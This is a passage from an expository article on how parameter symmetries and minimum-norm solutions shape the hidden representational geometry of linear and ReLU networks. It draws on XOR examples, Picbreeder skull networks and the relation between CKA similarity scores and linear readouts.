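For a network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and hidden activations H for m training inputs, the average losses are

$$\text{input noise: } \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2 W_1\rVert^2 + c, \qquad \text{weight noise: } \tfrac{1}{2m}\left(\lVert H\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c'\right),$$

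where c and c′ don't depend on which solution the network uses, and the second formula assumes suitably scaled noise in the two layers. Input noise depends only on the product of the weight matrices, so it favours least-squares solutions, which include the elephant-shaped ones. Weight noise favours the minimum representation norm, whose geometry is unique.

Good performance on new data doesn't determine the geometry either, because test error also depends only on the product. So a task-like hidden geometry alone doesn't show that a linear network will generalise well.

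The same rule applies to the opening example. If noise affects the outgoing weights, including those set to zero, the ignored unit with response 3 increases the output variance tenfold because it raises the squared length of each hidden response from 1 to 10.

To test whether this holds in nonlinear networks, the group trained networks with 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered the weights in four ways that preserve the output: rescaling units, adding units whose outputs go unused, duplicating units, and changing weights from inputs that never vary in the data. The first three changes made the networks more sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise, and the last did the reverse. None of the changes affected the test error when there was almost no noise.

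They also reshaped one trained network's responses to 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants. This network kept the same predicted class for every training image, but its confidence could change, so its output was not necessarily the same.

### Two ways to solve XOR

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Its running example is XOR. The network receives two inputs, each +1 or −1, and must output yes if they differ and no if they are the same.

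Of 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units trained from random starting weights, 296 reached the target loss. These fell into six types, which form two families. Networks in one family use the difference between the inputs, and those in the other use the sum. The table gives the hidden responses of one idealised network from each family.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Difference network | Sum network |
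|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | No | (0, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
| +1, −1 | Yes | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) |
| −1, +1 | Yes | (1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| +1, +1 | No | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

The difference network adds its two activations and subtracts 0.71, while the sum network subtracts its two activations from 0.71. Both therefore output 0.71 for yes and −0.71 for no, but the difference network has the same hidden response to both "no" inputs, while the sum network has the same hidden response to both "yes" inputs. The networks also compute different functions, since their outputs have opposite signs when both input values are 0, a case that never occurs in training.

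We can now give the difference network nearly the same geometry as the sum network without changing its function. We copy the sum network's two units into the difference network, set the copies' outgoing weights to zero, and multiply their incoming weights by 10. The cosine similarity between the networks' uncentred Gram matrices rises from 0 to above 0.999.

Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden layer only through three operations and their inverses:

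- **Addition** introduces units that the output ignores or whose effects cancel.
- **Duplication** splits a unit into several copies that share its outgoing weights.
- **Scaling** multiplies a unit's activations by a constant and divides its outgoing weights by the same constant.

For ReLU networks, they use this to split the Gram matrix into two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{\sum_i \gamma_i\, f_i f_i^\top}_{\text{essential}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \gamma_j\, u_j u_j^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}} .$$

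Each $f_i$ or $u_j$ lists one unit's responses to all the inputs. The factor γ grows with the number of copies and with the square of their scale, so it can be any positive number. A ReLU unit switches on at a boundary in the input space, and the network's function may bend there. The essential part comes from units at boundaries where the function actually bends, and no sequence of these operations can remove every unit from such a boundary. The rest is the auxiliary part, which can be anything that other ReLU units could produce from the same inputs.

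Wider networks can compute the same function with a greater range of similarity scores to a fixed reference, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. When the test inputs have more dimensions than there are inputs, as is typical for photographs, the widest possible range usually runs from almost perfect agreement to almost perfect disagreement. The proof guarantees the widest possible range once a network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more hidden units than the function needs, where P is the number of test inputs. That is 4,949 extra units for 100 photographs and 499,499 for 1,000. Smaller networks may have a narrower range, so the theorem doesn't show that every similarity score from a real experiment is arbitrary.

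### Movement without a change in function

A training path can be long even if the network's function never changes, because function doesn't determine geometry. In the example with four photographs, suppose the ignored unit's response to the outdoor scenes grows from 0 to 6. The path of Gram matrices is straight and 87 degrees long, with a tortuosity of 1, and no output changes. If the response then returns to 0, the path is 174 degrees long and ends where it began, so the tortuosity is undefined.

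Ordinary gradient descent wouldn't follow this path. The unit's outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights receive no gradient, and once the loss reaches its minimum, the other weights stop changing too. Weight decay can produce the second half of the path, though, because it shrinks the incoming weights of an ignored unit even when this doesn't affect the loss. A network could therefore finish learning a task and afterwards travel 87 degrees towards a geometry that reflects the task. Random batches of training data can also move a network along its solution manifold, an effect examined in several studies that Braun and colleagues cite.

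The distance measure determines which of these movements are visible. A rotation that the outgoing weights undo changes the units' covariance, which Krishnagopal tracks, but not the Gram matrix or the predictions. Growth in a unit that does not affect the output changes both the covariance and the Gram matrix. Recording the predictions, the Gram matrix and the covariance at every checkpoint would therefore show whether the function changed, the relations between inputs changed, or the representation only rotated.

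Even a rotation can matter to an observer or to another part of a brain. In the random walks, Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the hidden layer at the start and kept it fixed. The decoder's accuracy fell quickly, although the network's output never changed. Neuroscientists have found similar drift in the neural responses of animals whose behaviour is stable, so drift needn't mean that an animal is learning or forgetting.

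### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the cases so far, researchers deliberately built different representations of the same function. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same function through different search processes.

Each network produces a single picture. Its inputs are a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and its output is the pixel's colour. Since the inputs cover a square, plotting any hidden unit's activations as a picture shows how the unit responds across all of them.

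The first set of networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by neural networks. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software then randomly changed the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections, to produce the next generation. Users had no fixed target and could continue from pictures that others had published. They produced thousands of interesting pictures this way, from which Kumar and colleagues chose a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

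To make the comparison, they converted each Picbreeder network into a layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The resulting pictures look the same as the originals.

They look very different inside. The evolved skull network has left-right symmetry from an early layer onwards, and separate units for the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The converted network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contains many more, often with fine, irregular detail, and seems to become symmetric only at the output.

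The group also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight over a range, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture at each value. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and changing one weight in the apple network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, sweeps usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained representations "fractured" and "entangled". A representation is fractured if it stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, such as separate descriptions of the skull's two halves. It is entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent, such as an apple's stem and its colour. They call the opposite ideal a unified factored representation.

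They attribute the difference to the path. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything resembled a skull, and a face also came before the skull, so later generations could build on both. Gradient descent went more directly to the finished picture and, in their view, never learned symmetry as a separate regularity. If they are right, a roundabout path can produce a better representation than a direct one, and the final outputs aren't enough to tell which path a network took. However, they compare the paths by eye, without measuring length or directness.

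The trained network probably doesn't contain the same tidy features along different axes. The group checked this by plotting the principal components of each layer and by changing the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network remained disorderly under both tests, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways. Networks with only ReLU units also looked fractured.

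It is much harder to tell what caused the difference, because the two processes differ in whether they have a target, whether people guide them, how they change the weights, and whether the network starts small and grows. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm, although a large network isn't necessarily fractured.

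The weight sweeps also favour Picbreeder. Its users chose among pictures drawn by networks with randomly changed weights, so they had little to choose from when a network's offspring all looked like noise. Picbreeder therefore selected, at least indirectly, for weights that can change without ruining the picture, which is almost what a sweep tests. Gradient descent on one fixed picture doesn't select for this. The researchers also picked the sweeps in the paper to show both methods at their best. They have published all the others but report no overall score.

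Robustness to weight noise differs from the property that interests Kumar and colleagues. They count a weight that opens the skull's mouth as a sign of a good representation. But changing that weight alters many pixels and so causes a large error, which is a weakness under the theorem on weight noise. Minimum-norm training might therefore make the trained skull network more robust without giving it a weight that controls the mouth.

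The evidence from three single-picture networks doesn't establish that large models have the same problem. The group suggests that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation of symmetry, but leaves this experiment for later. Its examples from language models concern outputs. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. Such errors suggest that a model handles similar questions differently, but they don't show that it has two separate mechanisms for addition.

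### When the minimum norm makes the geometry unique

The minimum-norm results are a serious objection to the claim that geometry is arbitrary, and Theiss and colleagues prove a version of them for nonlinear networks. The first section's ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 20 and an outgoing weight of 0.3. Its effect on the output depends on the product of the weights, 6, but its contribution to the Gram matrix is proportional to the square of the incoming weight, 400. With the product fixed at 6, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when both weights are √6, or about 2.45, which makes the contribution proportional to 6. At the minimum weight norm, each unit therefore contributes to the geometry in proportion to its effect on the function.

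The minimum also removes the auxiliary part, because an ignored unit has a cost and no benefit. What remains is

$$G = \sum_q \lVert \beta_q \rVert\, f_q f_q^\top ,$$

where $\beta_q$ measures how sharply the function bends at boundary q, and $f_q$ lists the responses of a unit there with incoming weights of length 1. (In some cases two units facing opposite ways share a boundary, and the term splits between them.) Under conditions that all six types of XOR solution meet, this geometry is the same however wide the network is.

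Each function has a unique minimum-norm geometry, but different functions can solve the same task. The difference network and the sum network both solve XOR, for example, and each has its own minimum-norm geometry. Two networks could therefore learn the same training data equally well, both with the smallest possible weights for their functions, and still represent the data differently.

The proof is also limited to networks with one hidden layer, and it compares only those related by the symmetries that the group catalogued. These may not be all the networks with the same function. Its conditions can fail too. For example, if a unit that the function depends on outputs zero on all the test inputs, the minimum representation norm may not exist, because the unit's incoming weights can grow indefinitely without increasing the norm.

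Neither theory shows that training reaches a minimum-norm solution. Small starting weights lead linear networks close to one, and weight decay also favors such solutions, but large starting weights can leave a lot of arbitrary structure in place. Braun and colleagues therefore treat the link between geometry and function as a tendency of some training methods, one that researchers have to justify assuming in each case.

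### What a similarity score implies about readouts

Another reply is that these arguments use "function" too narrowly. An ignored unit has no effect on the current output, but a later layer or a new task could use it. If function includes everything a simple readout could extract, adding the outdoor–indoor unit changes the function a great deal.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes this connection exact. Suppose every input has a numerical answer to a question, such as +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. For each of two layers, Harvey et al. find the linear readout that best balances agreement with these answers against the size of its weights. They then measure how well the two readouts agree and average this over random questions whose answers for different inputs are uncorrelated. After normalisation,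 the result equals CKA. Penalising the readout's activity instead of its weights gives a score based on canonical correlations.

In the four-photograph example, the readout is proportional to the centred Gram matrix multiplied by the list of answers. The table gives the size of the readout for two questions.

| Question | Original layer | With the ignored unit |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle? | 2 | 2 |
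| Outdoors or indoors? | 0 | 36 |

Readouts from the two layers agree completely on the question that the network answers. Their CKA is only 0.06 because the average includes the other question, for which one layer gives a strong readout and the other gives none. A low CKA shows that different information is easy to read out from the layers, but not that the networks use different information.

Harvey and colleagues also relate these readouts to Procrustes distance. For suitably normalised layers, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average. The reverse holds only if the two layers' Gram matrices differ in few directions. When both Gram matrices have a total variation of 1 and the average squared difference between readouts is 0.01, the squared Procrustes distance is at most 0.14 if the matrices effectively differ in two directions, but can be up to 0.71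 if they effectively differ in 50.

These results are theorems, so they hold for any pair of layers, including layers of deep nonlinear networks. But they apply to linear regression on a fixed set of inputs, not to classifiers or the nonlinear layers that often come next. They also average over questions, most of which have no practical interest, so two layers can agree closely on average and still disagree on a question that matters.

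*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using stitching, the test that joins parts of two networks. It finds that similar representations are sufficient for this kind of functional similarity but not necessary. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' proof that networks with identical hidden layers can compute different functions, because stitching tests what a network could do with a representation, while their proof concerns what it actually does. The paper also finds that whether two representations count as similar depends on how flexible the map between them may be. Two layers that look different when only rotations are allowed may count as the same under a more flexible map.

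Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could also choose the questions in advance instead of averaging over random ones. With "animal or vehicle?" as the only question, the normalised similarity of the two layers in the example rises from 0.06 to 1.
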